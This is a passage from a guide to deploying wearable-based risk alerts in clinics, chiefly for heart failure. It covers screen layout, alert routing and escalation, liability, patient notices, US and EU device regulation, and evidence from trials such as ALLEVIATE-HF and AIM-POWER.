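### A one-screen layout for a 90-second review

Ninety seconds is tight, given that clinicians using AICare took 118 seconds per patient on average and those using MIND had six minutes. The layout below therefore shows only what the nurse needs to choose an action. Its times are estimates for the woman with heart failure and exclude phone calls and writing notes.

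| Part of the screen, from top to bottom | What it shows | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Patient and risk | Aged 70, heart failure. 18% risk of a heart failure admission within 30 days, up from 10% two weeks ago. Alert threshold 15%. | 10 seconds |
| Suggested action | Call today. If no exception applies, follow the clinic's plan for extra diuretics. | 10 seconds |
| Main changes | Night heart rate 78, usually 60 to 72. Weight up 2 kg. Steps down by a third. | 20 seconds |
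| Data quality | 6 of 7 nights recorded. No new watch or software. At her usual heart rate, her risk would be 13%. | 15 seconds |
| Exceptions to check | Current drugs, dose changes in the past week, latest blood pressure and kidney results, signs of infection | 25 seconds |
| Decision | Accept the action, choose another and give a reason, or report faulty data | 10 seconds |

The top line shows the percentage beside a small graph of its trend, because the direction matters as much as the level. The line also repeats the threshold so that the nurse can see how narrowly the woman's score crossed it. A colour can mark the urgency, but the words should also state it for colour-blind staff.

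The suggested action comes early because the nurse has to decide on it. The button to accept it is at the bottom, below the data quality and the exceptions, so she passes them before reaching it. This is a mild form of the checking that AICare's senior users did on their own initiative. A nurse in a hurry can still scroll past them, so the whole layout has to fit on the screen without scrolling.

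The middle section needs to show only three changes. Zhu and colleagues recommend showing the overall trend and the top three reasons first, and longer lists on request. Fixed sentences can describe the three changes without a language model, which removes one source of error and gives every nurse the same wording. If the clinic uses a language model, the best place for it is a longer summary one click away, with each statement linked to the readings behind it.

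The exceptions get the most time because they can make the suggested action dangerous. They also come from the health record rather than the watch, so the nurse would have to search other screens for them if they were left out. The time studies of implanted-device clinics suggest that such searching and administration take far longer than judging the data.

A nurse who suspects a reading is wrong can report faulty data instead of just dismissing the alert. These reports also give the developer a record of which readings fail and on which devices. The nurse can open full charts, comparisons with other patients or the chat window with one click.

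When the woman has too few valid nights for a score, the top line should read "Not enough data since Monday" in a neutral colour, and the suggested action should change to match.

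## Who receives the alert, when, and who must act

The risk score for the woman with heart failure will probably cross the threshold while she is at home and nobody at the clinic has her record open. A well-designed screen can't help her until someone opens it, so the clinic has to decide who receives the alert, how it reaches them, and what happens if they are asleep, on leave or with another patient.

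### Five ways to deliver a score

| Channel | Urgency it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Interrupting alert (a window that opens over the health record) | A decision the clinician can take during the visit | It appears only when someone opens the record, and staff learn to click it away |
| Inbox message | A few days | It sits among test results and prescription requests, and nobody reads it while the recipient is away |
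| Daily worklist | One to several days | Nobody works through it at weekends, and patients low on the list may never get a call |
| Summary before a visit | Weeks or months | It comes too late for a patient who gets worse between visits |
| Separate portal | Questions that staff choose to look up | Staff have to remember to log in |

An interrupting alert appears only when someone has the patient's record open, so it can arrive late even though it sounds like the most urgent of the five channels. If the woman's score crossed the threshold on a Tuesday night, the alert might not appear until her next appointment, three months later. This channel works best for a score that the software calculates when the patient arrives.

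None of the five is fast enough when a patient needs a response within hours. Those alerts require a phone call or a page to someone on duty, and a clinic that cannot answer them at night should not offer to monitor for events that develop overnight.

A heart failure score that gives about six days' warning suits a daily worklist. For patients who stayed below the threshold, the score can also go into a summary before each visit, as one physician in Mak and colleagues' interviews wanted. But if a clinic sends one alert through several channels, two nurses may both call the patient, or each may assume the other has called. Staff need a single place to close the alert, even if they also get reminders elsewhere.

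Vendors often start with a separate portal because it needs no connection to the health record. It is the easiest channel for staff to forget, so they need a message when they should check it.

### The Vanderbilt trial of interrupting alerts

In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial comparing an alert that interrupted clinicians with one that did not. The risk score used hospital records (diagnoses, drugs, past visits and demographic details) but no wearable data. The six-month trial took place at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States, in neurology clinics that did not screen every patient for suicide risk.

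When a patient checked in, the model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. If the estimated risk was 2% or more, the software randomly chose one of two displays. In one, a window opened over the record, prompting the clinician to assess the patient's risk. In the other, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the patient summary panel, and the same window opened only if the clinician hovered over them.

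| | Interrupting alert | Quiet display |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician chose to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

In the second row, clinicians chose to assess the patient about 11 times as often with the interrupting alert. Walsh and colleagues describe this difference as 18-fold, which is the odds ratio (17.7, 95% confidence interval 6.4 to 48.8).

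The third row is the more reliable guide to what clinicians did, because 58 of their 121 decisions to assess a patient after an interrupting alert had no documented assessment. Some clinicians may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have picked that option just to close the alert. A year earlier, when the same clinics had no alerts, clinicians documented an assessment at 8% of visits by patients with similar predicted risk. The interrupting alert therefore seems to have improved on ordinary practice and the quiet display does not, but this comparison was not randomised.

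The alerts were also rare. Only 8% of visits met the threshold, and 71 clinicians received a total of 289 interrupting alerts in six months, or about four each, so alert fatigue had little chance to develop. A nurse who gets 24 alerts a day is unlikely to respond to them at the same rate.

The trial cannot show whether the assessments helped patients, because neither group had any recorded suicidal thoughts, suicide attempts or psychiatric admissions in the 30 days after a visit. Yet the average predicted risk was about 3.4%, which would mean about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The hospital's records could have missed attempts treated elsewhere, but the predicted risks were probably too high for these clinics.

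Studies of other decisions, such as isolating infectious patients, have also tended to find that alerts that interrupt clinicians change behaviour more than alerts that don't. Clinicians prefer alerts that don't interrupt, though they admit they may overlook them. The Vanderbilt result is a good reason not to rely on an icon in the corner of the record when a wearable score calls for action, even if clinicians prefer it.

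### From software to nurse to physician

The specification for the imaginary heart failure clinic already includes who handles alerts and by when. The software has to enforce those assignments and deadlines, which it can do by giving each alert a status, an owner and a timer.

| State of the alert | Owner | Time limit | If the limit passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent | Nurse practitioner on the rota | Open it within one working day | The alert moves to the deputy |
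| Opened | Whoever opened it | Start treatment, or record a reason for not doing so, within two working days of the alert | The alert moves to the duty cardiologist |
| Escalated | Duty cardiologist | Decide the same day | The software pages the head of the clinic |
| Treated | Nurse practitioner on the rota | Check symptoms, blood pressure and blood tests at the end of the course | The alert reopens |

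The clock stops only when someone records a decision, because a nurse can open an alert, take a phone call and forget it. The alert passes from one person to the next instead of going to a group. The junior doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed paid less attention to alerts that a whole team received.

Staff absences are easier to handle if the software checks the rota each morning to see who is responsible for alerts. An alert tied to one nurse's email address will go unanswered when she is on holiday or after she changes jobs. A clinic can test the system by sending an unannounced dummy alert once a month and seeing who answers.

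The clinic can keep many alerts from waiting overnight by choosing when the model runs. If a score needs one night of data, the model can run at 7 am, after the watch has uploaded the data, so that alerts arrive as the nurses start work. If it ran at 6 pm, every alert would wait at least until the next morning.

A long weekend can delay treatment until six days after the alert. If an alert arrives on a Thursday evening and the clinic is closed from Friday to Monday, the nurse has until the end of Tuesday to open it and until the end of Wednesday to start treatment. That delay is acceptable with HeartLogic, which has a median lead time of 34 days. With the LINK-HF chest patch, the median is 6.5 days, so almost no time would remain for the drug to work, and half of patients would have less than 6.5 days' warning. A clinic using the patch needs someone to go through the worklist at least once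 during a long weekend.

Full night cover makes sense only for patients above the second, much higher threshold, and only if the on-call doctor can do something at that hour. That doctor has probably never met the patient, so the alert has to include the patient's treatment plan, current drugs and phone number. Before promising night cover, the clinic can run the score on old data and count how many calls a month the on-call doctor would get. A patient who becomes severely breathless at 2 am should call an ambulance whatever their score.

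### When a patient's data stop

Patients without enough data for a score need a separate follow-up procedure. At the imaginary clinic, a nurse calls the patient after two days without a score. An automatic message on the first day, asking the patient to charge the watch and open the app, would make some of those calls unnecessary. If the patient doesn't answer two calls, staff ring her emergency contact, as they would after an alert.

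The nurse can pass any problem with the watch to someone else. In a survey by Mak and colleagues, staff wanted this kind of support, such as a help line or a "digital navigator" who helps patients with the technology.

The nurse also records why the data stopped. If the patient is in another hospital, this needs a note in the record. If she has lost interest, someone must decide whether to continue. When a patient leaves the programme, the clinic should tell her in writing that nobody is monitoring her any more, because she may otherwise keep wearing the watch and assume she is still being monitored.

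If 200 patients' devices stop sending data on the same morning, the likely cause is a failed server or a software update. The software should then send one alert to the technical staff instead of 200 to the nurses. Until they fix the fault, the nurses can call the patients whose last risk scores were highest.

### Four emails in the ILIA study

*The ILIA study* (Hiller, Emde and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan for a German trial of relapse monitoring in people with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder, a related illness that also affects mood. Half of the 110 outpatients, from eight psychiatric hospitals, will use a phone app for a year in addition to their usual care. The main outcome is how many patients need psychiatric hospital care again.

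The alerts come from a questionnaire, not from passive sensing. Once a week, the patient answers questions in the app about ten possible warning signs, such as poor sleep, anxiety and hearing voices, and whether each has changed since the week before. The patient chooses the tenth sign. If the answers cross a threshold, the patient enters an alert state for at least three weeks. During that time, the patient answers the questions twice a week, and the algorithm is more sensitive to further decline.

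Clinicians can see each patient's answers in a web portal at any time. The system also emails them in four cases, so they don't have to remember to check the portal.

| Email | Trigger | What the clinician should do |
|---|---|---|
| Alert begins | The answers cross the threshold | Speak to the patient promptly, agree on the next step and record it in the portal |
| Alert extended | The patient gets worse during an alert | The same |
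| Alert ends | Three weeks pass without further decline | Nothing |
| Silent patient | The patient misses two questionnaires in a row | Speak to the patient promptly |

If a patient's alert begins on 1 March and she gets clearly worse on 11 March, the three weeks start again and the alert ends on 1 April at the earliest. Her clinician gets only three emails in a month, two of which are requests for a conversation.

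The fourth email flags a patient's silence as a possible sign of relapse, which few risk scores do, but it arrives late. If a patient answers on 1 March and then misses 8 and 15 March, two weeks pass before anyone learns of the silence. Warning signs tend to appear several weeks before a relapse, so this delay could use up much of the time available to act. During an alert, when questions are sent twice a week, the delay is about one week.

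Hiller and colleagues leave the action to the clinician and the patient, who might agree on better sleep habits, a sick note, a change of medication or nothing at all. They contrast this with earlier text-message programmes for schizophrenia, which they call paternalistic because only clinicians received the warnings. Shared decisions suit an illness in which patients often stop drugs they did not want. But shared decisions also make the trial harder to interpret, because the intervention may differ between clinics. The study team plans to record at each three-monthly visit what clinicians did after each alert, which will at least show how much the intervention varied.

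The plan's weak point is timing. Clinician and patient should make contact "promptly", but Hiller and colleagues don't set a limit in hours, name a deputy or arrange cover for weekends. They note that in earlier text-message programmes, the effect on hospital admissions depended mainly on whether and how quickly clinicians reacted. They also make patient and clinician jointly responsible for making contact. This respects the patient, who receives the alert too, but they cite interviews in which people with schizophrenia often underestimated their risk of relapse. A patient who feels fine may not call, and a clinician may wait for the patient to do so.

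A clinic that copied the portal could keep the four triggers and make the clinician alone responsible for making the first call within one working day. It could send the "alert ends" message to the portal instead of the inbox, since that message requires no action.

### Liability for data nobody has read

Physicians in both the AMA survey and Mak and colleagues' interviews worried about liability, including for data nobody had opened. The fear is reasonable, but the risk depends heavily on what the clinic has promised.

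In countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, a patient who sues for negligence generally has to show that the clinician owed her a duty of care, fell below the standard of a reasonable colleague and harmed her as a result. A clinic that lends a patient a watch and tells her that nurses will check the data has probably taken on a duty to check them. A family doctor whose patient uploads a year of sleep data without asking is in a much stronger legal position. But a doctor who opens the data and sees something alarming would have a poor excuse for ignoring it because of where it came from.

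There is little settled law on unread data from consumer watches, so a clinic cannot know exactly what the law requires of it. Mak and colleagues note that consumer wearables lack standard protocols and clinical guidelines, so each clinician has to work out when to use them. A clinic should ask its lawyer and its insurer before the first patient enrols. The Vanderbilt team met the hospital's legal office before its trial began, to avoid creating unintended risks for the clinicians.

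That was wise, because at 295 of 307 visits with their quiet display, the record showed an elevated suicide risk score and the clinician registered no decision to assess the patient. If one of those patients had later attempted suicide, a lawyer could have asked why the clinician ignored the warning, even though the clinician might never have noticed it.

A clinic is safer if it imports only the readings someone will review and says so in a written policy. Importing every reading "just in case" offers little protection, because the clinic then holds time-stamped data that it has no staff to review. The policy also has to be realistic, because a promise to respond in one day can be used as evidence against a clinic that usually takes three.

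Recording a reason for each alert that leads to no action also helps, because it shows that someone exercised judgement, which is usually the issue in a negligence claim. But this takes time, and a doctor who writes "stable, no change" 20 times a day is no longer giving each alert much thought.

### What to tell patients

The patients at Vanderbilt did not know they were in a trial. The hospital's ethics board waived consent because asking for it might have prompted a conversation about suicide. A patient who wears a watch for her clinic, however, knows that it is sending data and will assume that someone is looking at the data.

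She needs to know when staff look, how soon they would call, and what she should do in the meantime. A notice for the imaginary clinic might read:

> We check your watch data once a day, Monday to Friday. Nobody looks at it at night, at weekends or on public holidays. If anything in it worries us, we will call you within two working days. If we don't call, that does not mean you are well. If you feel worse, ring us and don't wait for our call. If you have chest pain or severe trouble breathing, call an ambulance.

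The fifth sentence matters because the clinic's model misses one in five patients who go into hospital. A patient who relies on the watch to catch problems may put off calling about symptoms she would otherwise have reported.

The clinic should discuss the notice when the patient enrols, and Medicare already requires patients' consent to remote monitoring. Few people remember a form they signed six months ago, so the app can repeat the main point when it matters, for example by showing "Next checked: Tuesday morning" before a long weekend. This is especially important if patients see their own alerts, as they do in ILIA, where a storm cloud on the app's home screen means that the patient has got significantly worse. A patient who sees the cloud on a Friday evening should also be able to see when her clinician will look at the alert.

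Patients may also confuse the clinic's alerts with the watchmaker's. US policy for wellness products allows a watch to show a message suggesting that its wearer consider seeing a health professional when a reading is outside the normal range, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *FDA continues to ease regulatory hurdles for wearable health products*. The clinic doesn't receive that message and should say so in its notice.

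### When a score is a medical device in the United States

US law treats most software that helps to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. In 2016, Congress made an exception for some software that supports clinicians' decisions. It has to meet four criteria, which the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) interprets:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test device, or a signal or pattern from a system of sensors.
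2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision with recommendations and does not give a specific diagnosis or order.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not have to rely mainly on the software.

The first criterion matters for wearables because it excludes software that uses a signal or pattern from the exception. A signal is what a sensor system measures in or on the body for a medical purpose, often continuously. A pattern is a series of repeated measurements, such as an ECG tracing or a day of readings from a glucose sensor. One blood pressure reading at an appointment is neither, so software can use it and still qualify for the exception. The FDA accepts that single and continuous readings lie on a continuum,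 and gives examples instead of a cut-off.

| What the software does | FDA's position | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Uses a COPD patient's age and average daily steps to list follow-up options, such as a visit or a lung test | Not a device, if the clinician can review the basis | It offers options, and nothing is urgent |
| Uses weight, smoking, blood pressure and a natriuretic peptide test to predict future heart disease or stroke | FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules | Only one output makes clinical sense |
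| Does the same for the next 24 hours | Device | The decision is urgent |
| Uses daily heart rate, blood oxygen, blood pressure or other wearable data to predict a heart failure admission | Device | The output is specific and the decision is urgent |
| Uses hourly heart rate and blood oxygen to warn of deterioration | Device | It analyses a pattern, and the decision is urgent |

The fourth row describes the score in this guide almost exactly, so a company that sells such a score in the United States should plan for device regulation. Two FDA officials repeated the example in a March presentation, *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026).

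The FDA does not list the first criterion among those that this score fails, so readers may assume that the score meets it. Daily values from a watch thus seem to count as medical information, while hourly values are a pattern. Switching from hourly to daily values would not help a developer, though, because software that predicts an admission fails other criteria.

The software could avoid regulation by following the COPD example and listing options for the next visit, without a percentage or an alert. That might be useful for slow changes, but the woman with heart failure would lose the warning that makes the score worth having.

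The guidance is not binding, and it has changed. Faruq and Deoras explain that urgency used to count under both the third and fourth criteria and now counts only under the fourth. The FDA's reason is automation bias, or over-reliance on software, which grows when there is no time to check. This bias can lead clinicians to follow bad advice or a nurse to overlook a sick patient because no alert came.

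### What the FDA wants clinicians to see

To meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its accompanying documents give the clinician, in plain language:

- the purpose of the software, its intended users and the patients it is for
- the data it needs, how to obtain them and how good they have to be
- how the algorithm works in general, which data the developer used, and how well it did in validation studies, including any groups in which it is untested or unreliable

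The output should show the facts about the patient that are relevant to the recommendation and flag any missing, corrupted or unexpected data. In the COPD example, the clinician sees the patient's average steps over time beside those of similar patients, with a warning if many days are missing or the step count varies widely. The FDA also advises developers to put the most important information first and keep the rest easy to access, to avoid overload.

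The 90-second screen for the woman with heart failure should show her changes from baseline and "6 of 7 nights recorded" because they concern her. The validation results can go behind a link for the nurse to read once during training.

Strictly speaking, these recommendations apply to software whose maker wants to keep it outside device regulation. A heart failure score is a device however much it explains, and the guidance does not cover what labels a device needs. In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, covering marketing applications and oversight throughout a product's life, but it has not finalized the draft. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finishing it is among the agency's top priorities for the 12 months from October 2026. Until it is final, a buyer can use the list above as questions for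 the vendor, since a company whose score has been reviewed should be able to answer all of them.

### European rules

The European Union has no equivalent of the US exception for software whose reasoning a clinician can check. *MDCG 2019-11* (2026), by the consultancy OpenRegulatory, explains that whether software is a medical device in the EU depends on its intended purpose, meaning what the maker claims it is for, not on how it works. A tool that suggests follow-up for COPD patients from their step counts could therefore be exempt in the United States but a medical device in the EU.

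A product's risk class determines how strictly regulators check it. Rule 11 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation (quoted by the Johner Institute, a German consultancy) normally puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in class IIa. The software moves up to class IIb if those decisions could seriously worsen a person's health or lead to surgery, and to class III if they could cause death or irreversible harm.

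A score that guides diuretic doses could plausibly belong in class IIb, since a missed alert or an unnecessary dose can put a patient in hospital. A strict reader could argue for class III, because heart failure can be fatal. An independent body has to assess any product in class IIa or above before it goes on sale.

Developers can seldom avoid this by describing the product as only monitoring, for which Rule 11 has a separate clause. The Medical Device Coordination Group (MDCG), which represents the member states, says in its *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) that monitoring software usually informs diagnosis or treatment and so falls under the main clause. The guidance is not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the rule means.

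The European Commission has proposed revising the rule so that software with little effect on patients is not placed in a high risk class, according to RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. A score that leads directly to a change in medication would be unlikely to benefit from this revision.

AI-based scores also come under the EU's AI Act, which treats AI medical devices as high-risk if they need an independent assessment. The Commission had proposed exempting medical devices from most of the Act, but the member states and the European Parliament agreed on 7 May 2026 to keep them fully covered, according to the law firm Gleiss Lutz.

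The Act comes closer than the US guidance to requiring makers to inform the people who use a regulated product. Once its high-risk rules apply to medical devices, makers will have to supply instructions that cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and the human oversight it needs. They will also have to design the product so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias and override it. The Act does not specify what the screen must show, so a maker could comply by putting the information in a long manual that nurses don't read. A clinic that wants gaps in a patient's data shown beside the score should require this in the purchase contract.

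## Trials in heart failure: did alerts change treatment and outcomes?

Even an approved heart failure score, shown clearly to a nurse with time to read it, helps patients only if the nurse responds to the alert, treatment changes as a result, and the new treatment prevents illness. In most of the heart failure studies, clinicians responded to alerts but often left treatment unchanged. In ALLEVIATE-HF, a randomised trial with 711 patients, the patients whose alerts could lead to treatment did no better than the others.

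Researchers can count responses to alerts without a comparison group, but they need one to show that alerts changed treatment or outcomes. Even without alerts, doctors frequently adjust heart failure drugs, and patients who have recently been ill often improve.

| Study | Patients | Source of the data | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINK-HF2 pilot | 27 | Chest patch | None |
| LINK-HF2 main trial | 176 | Chest patch | Random half, who wore the patch with alerts off |
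| HeartLogic alert study | 104 | Implanted defibrillator | None |
| Liverpool cohort | 188 | Implanted pacemaker or defibrillator | None |
| AIM-POWER | 122 | Home readings of weight, blood pressure and heart rate | Random half, who had usual care |
| ZOLL sensor study | 522 | Patch that detects fluid in the lungs | Separate group with hidden data, not random |
| ALLEVIATE-HF | 711 | Loop recorder | Random half, who had usual care |
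| Consumer-wearable pilot | 71 | Patients' own watches and other devices | Past Medicare admission rates |

### LINK-HF2: fast responses to a chest patch

In the observational LINK-HF study, a chest patch gave a median of 6.5 days' warning of hospital admission, but the study did not show that the patch can prevent admissions. Mutirangura and colleagues point out that 98% of the patients were men and that the researchers had no separate group on which to check the algorithm. Even so, *The continuum of prevention and heart failure in cardiovascular medicine*, a joint statement by two American medical societies, cites LINK-HF as an example when it suggests that wearables may improve outcomes for some patients.

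In LINK-HF2, clinicians at US veterans' hospitals received the patch's alerts. In the two-site pilot, Sideris, Weir and Schmalfuss (2024) found that clinicians responded to 95% of notifications within 24 hours and that 26.7% led to a clinical action.

These figures don't show whether the clinicians made the right decisions. Leaving treatment alone was correct if most of the other notifications were false alarms, but if many came from patients who were retaining fluid and still felt well, clinicians missed chances to treat them early. The 95% figure comes from 27 patients in a research project, so it is a poor guide to how quickly a clinic monitoring several hundred patients would respond.

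The researchers interviewed 13 clinicians. Responding to a notification took them considerable effort, which included reading the health record, contacting the patient and consulting colleagues. How much trust and advice a notification needed to convey depended on the recipient's role. Before the main trial, the team worked on communication technology, patient education and the link to the health record, and adjusted the algorithm to reduce false alerts.

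MedPath's *Continuous Wearable Monitoring Analytics to Improve Outcomes in Heart Failure* describes the main trial, which had a strong design. Patients were to join as they left hospital after an admission for heart failure and wear the patch for 90 days. The software sent alerts for a randomly chosen half, and clinicians followed a written plan that could call for a drug change or an appointment. The other half wore the same patch without alerts, so any effect of simply wearing a device should have been the same in both groups.

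Syfrah's copy of the trial's registry entry shows that the trial enrolled 176 of the 240 patients planned and finished in October 2024. The official registry posted results on 28 April 2026 (NCT04502563). Syfrah's copy gives that date but not the admission rates, so anyone judging the patch would need to look them up in the official registry.

The trial was too small to show whether alerts reduced heart failure readmissions, whatever the rates are. If 20% of control patients returned to hospital with heart failure within 90 days and the alerts halved that to 10%, a trial with 88 patients in each group would have only about an even chance of finding a statistically significant difference. Its planners described it as a feasibility study to help them design a larger trial.

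### What clinicians did after alerts from implants

In *Prospective evaluation of the multisensor HeartLogic algorithm for heart failure monitoring*, the Italian study of 100 alerts, clinicians learned something new from 43 alerts and acted on them. Each patient had a named nurse and a named doctor, and a nurse phoned after every alert. Clinicians judged 40 alerts not meaningful for heart failure. Eight of these coincided with other treatment changes, three coincided with lung problems, and 29 had no explanation.

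The 60% share of meaningful alerts in the Italian study is much higher than the 11.3% positive predictive value in MultiSENSE, the study that validated HeartLogic, partly because the two studies used different definitions. MultiSENSE counted an alert as true only if an admission for worsening heart failure followed. The Italian study also counted early symptoms and any alert that led clinicians to act, so a clinician could make an alert "meaningful" by responding to it.

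A phone call can uncover a treatment problem that an alert doesn't identify, as one case shows. A 67-year-old man's index crossed the threshold on 8 January 2019, but he told the nurse that he felt no worse. A week later the alert was still active, and the nurse rang again. He still had no symptoms, but he mentioned that he had stopped taking his diuretic at the end of December. After consulting the doctor, the nurse advised him to restart it. He did, and the alert ended on 29 January. Asking about missed drugs in the first call could have saved a week.

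The study also compared alerts with routine monthly checks. Staff found 11 events that needed action in 1,113 monthly transmissions (1%), whereas 43% of alerts needed action. This supports checking patients when an alert arrives instead of on a fixed date, but the comparison somewhat favored alerts, because staff usually dealt with an alert about two weeks before the next monthly check, leaving fewer problems to find at that check.

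The 104 patients had 16 heart failure admissions over a median of 13 months, and five of those admissions occurred without an alert. The admission rate was low, but the study had no control group, so it cannot show that the alerts lowered it.

*Use of CIED Generated Heart Failure Risk Score (HFRS) Alerts* (Garner, Lunt and colleagues, 2022) describes a different system in Liverpool. Medtronic pacemakers and defibrillators calculated a risk score, and the hospital passed "high risk" alerts to eight community heart failure teams or to its own specialist nurse. Over two years, devices in 188 of 749 patients sent 367 alerts.

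| Result | Number |
|---|---|
| Alerts after which staff reached the patient | 303 (83%) |
| Alerts that needed no intervention | 128 (35%) |
| Alerts that led to a review by a family doctor's, heart failure nursing or palliative care team | 110 |
| Alerts that led to a cardiology appointment | 47 |
| Unplanned hospital admissions within six weeks | 53, of which 24 were for heart failure |

Of the 128 alerts that needed no intervention, 68 came from patients without symptoms, 49 from patients who were already improving and 11 from patients whose problem staff had already treated. Under the MANAGE-HF rules, a lack of symptoms would not have justified doing nothing. Garner and colleagues acknowledge that some of these patients may have become ill later.

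Staff also responded to alerts with treatments other than diuretics, including procedures to control heart rhythm, intravenous iron and upgraded devices. For 18 patients, they began planning end-of-life care and switched off the defibrillator's shocks. An alert can prompt a useful conversation even when no treatment will keep the patient out of hospital, but counting only admissions would not measure this benefit.

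Garner and colleagues propose that the service reduced illness, and 88% of the staff who gave feedback thought it improved patients' health. But the study followed only patients who had sent an alert, with no comparison group. More than a quarter of them had an unplanned admission within six weeks, and it is unclear whether that share would have been higher without the service.

Nobody complained much about the workload, but the service had spread the alerts over 40 community nurses and one specialist nurse, so each handled fewer than five a year. With so few alerts, some felt they were losing familiarity with the system and became reluctant to use it. A clinic that expects few alerts should give them to two or three people, so that each sees enough to stay in practice.

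### AIM-POWER: advice every two weeks

Fewer than one in three Americans with heart failure and a weakly pumping heart receive the recommended drugs. In *Digital Platform to Optimize Guideline-Directed Heart Failure Therapy*, DeVore, Majmudar and colleagues (2026) tested whether software could help more of them get those drugs. Their trial, AIM-POWER, randomly assigned 122 such patients at 21 US sites to the software or to usual care for 90 days.

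Patients in the software group measured their weight once a day and their blood pressure and heart rate twice a day. Every two weeks, the software, BiovitalsHF, used these readings to recommend which drugs the site's clinicians should start or adjust. It did not have to predict deterioration, and nobody had to interrupt other work to answer an alert.

DeVore and colleagues scored treatment from 0 to 8, with higher scores meaning that a patient was closer to the best recommended combination of drugs. The average score was 3.8 at the start. After 90 days, it had risen by 1.72 points with the software and 0.44 points with usual care, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance. This is the clearest evidence in heart failure that software using patient-generated health data can change treatment.

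The trial doesn't show that patients did better. Its main outcome was the drug score, and 122 patients followed for three months would have had too few admissions for a reliable comparison. Better drug treatment probably helps in the long run, but that is an inference from large trials in other patients, which showed that several of these drugs prevent admissions.

The trial also can't separate the effect of the software's advice from that of the regular prompt. A nurse who phoned each patient every two weeks, with a blood pressure chart and a copy of the guidelines to hand, might have achieved some of the same gain. A clinic choosing between the software and another nurse would need a trial that compared the two.

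A risk estimate is less useful without a recommended action. In one randomised trial, hospital doctors received an estimate of each heart failure patient's risk of dying within a year. The estimates did not change what the doctors prescribed or how many patients died or returned to hospital.

### The ZOLL sensor and other ways to detect fluid

The most encouraging result for a wearable comes from a patch made by ZOLL. The patch sends radio waves into the chest and estimates fluid in the lungs from the signal that returns. It also records heart rate, an ECG, breathing, activity and posture.

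Boehmer, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a Novel Wearable Sensor on Heart Failure Rehospitalization*, enrolled 522 people at 93 sites within ten days of leaving hospital. All were to wear the patch for up to 90 days. Clinicians received the data for one group and could use them to adjust treatment, while the other group's data stayed hidden from both patients and clinicians.

The analysis covered 494 people, of whom 82 were readmitted with heart failure within 90 days. The readmission rate was 38% lower in the group whose clinicians saw the data (hazard ratio 0.62, P = 0.03). According to *From Wristbands to Implants*, clinicians would have to monitor about 14 patients to prevent one readmission. Based on these figures, about 20% of the control group (roughly 49 people) and 13% of the monitored group (roughly 33) were readmitted.

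The researchers did not assign patients to the groups at random, and they enrolled the two groups over slightly different periods. The gap of about 16 patients is small enough that slightly healthier patients in one group, or a change in hospital practice between the two periods, could explain it. Mutirangura and colleagues suggest that patchy wear and slow responses may have led the study to underestimate the benefit. That is possible, but the lack of randomisation could just as easily have led it to overestimate the benefit.

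The monitored group also gained 12 points more than the control group on a quality-of-life questionnaire, a large difference. But those patients knew they were being monitored, which may have made them feel better or answer more positively. This knowledge is less likely to affect hospital admissions, though a doctor who can see that the fluid in a patient's lungs is decreasing may feel safer sending her home.

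Other studies of fluid-detecting devices had similar results. *Efficacy of wearable devices detecting pulmonary congestion in heart failure* pooled trials with 958 patients and found 37% fewer heart failure admissions and deaths when a wearable guided treatment (95% confidence interval 9% to 56%). The review compares this favourably with the benefit of established heart failure drugs, but the drugs were tested in much larger, blinded trials, and results varied moderately between the wearable trials.

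Mutirangura and colleagues describe a randomised trial of Audicor, a hand-held device that records heart sounds and an ECG. Patients whose doctors used the device to guide treatment had 43 readmission events, compared with 61 among those whose doctors relied on symptoms.

The newest result comes from HF-TRACK, a study of a device that stays in the home and checks for swelling caused by retained fluid, so patients don't have to wear it. *Heartfelt Edema Monitor Improves HF Outcomes, May Provide Durable Benefit* (Cleland, 2026) describes the reduction in repeat heart failure events as "potentially significant", which is a good reason to wait for the full figures.

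### ALLEVIATE-HF: alerts, nurses and no benefit

ALLEVIATE-HF tested the whole path from sensor to treatment. Between September 2020 and June 2025, researchers at 52 US sites implanted a Reveal LINQ loop recorder in 711 people with heart failure. Their average age was 71, and 46% were women. All had symptoms and either a recent admission, recent intravenous treatment or a high natriuretic peptide level. In 68%, the heart still pumped a normal or nearly normal share of its blood.

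The device's risk score used electrical resistance in the chest, breathing rate, atrial fibrillation, heart rate and its variation, and activity. For the 357 patients in the intervention group, high-risk alerts went to a central team of nurses, who checked for reasons not to treat. If they found none, the patient took extra diuretics at home for four days, following a plan a doctor had already prescribed. The 354 control patients had the same implant and received standard care.

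The treatment was safe. The American College of Cardiology reports three serious drug-related adverse events in 931 interventions (0.3%), below the 5% limit the researchers had set in advance.

The intervention did not improve the main outcome, however. This combined cardiovascular deaths, heart failure events soon after an alert, a quality-of-life questionnaire and the distance patients could walk in six minutes. The researchers analysed it with a win ratio, which compares each patient in one group with each patient in the other, starting with the most serious outcome and moving to the next only if the two are tied. The result was 0.79, so intervention patients won 79 comparisons for every 100 they lost. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.62 to 1.01, which just includes 1, the value for no difference.

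The intervention group started with slightly better questionnaire scores, 66.2 against 63.1, which left less room for improvement and probably explains part of that apparent disadvantage. After adjusting for this difference, Butler, Kahwash and colleagues (2026) obtained a win ratio of 1.02 (interval 0.80 to 1.31). They call the trial's result neutral "under the tested implementation strategy".

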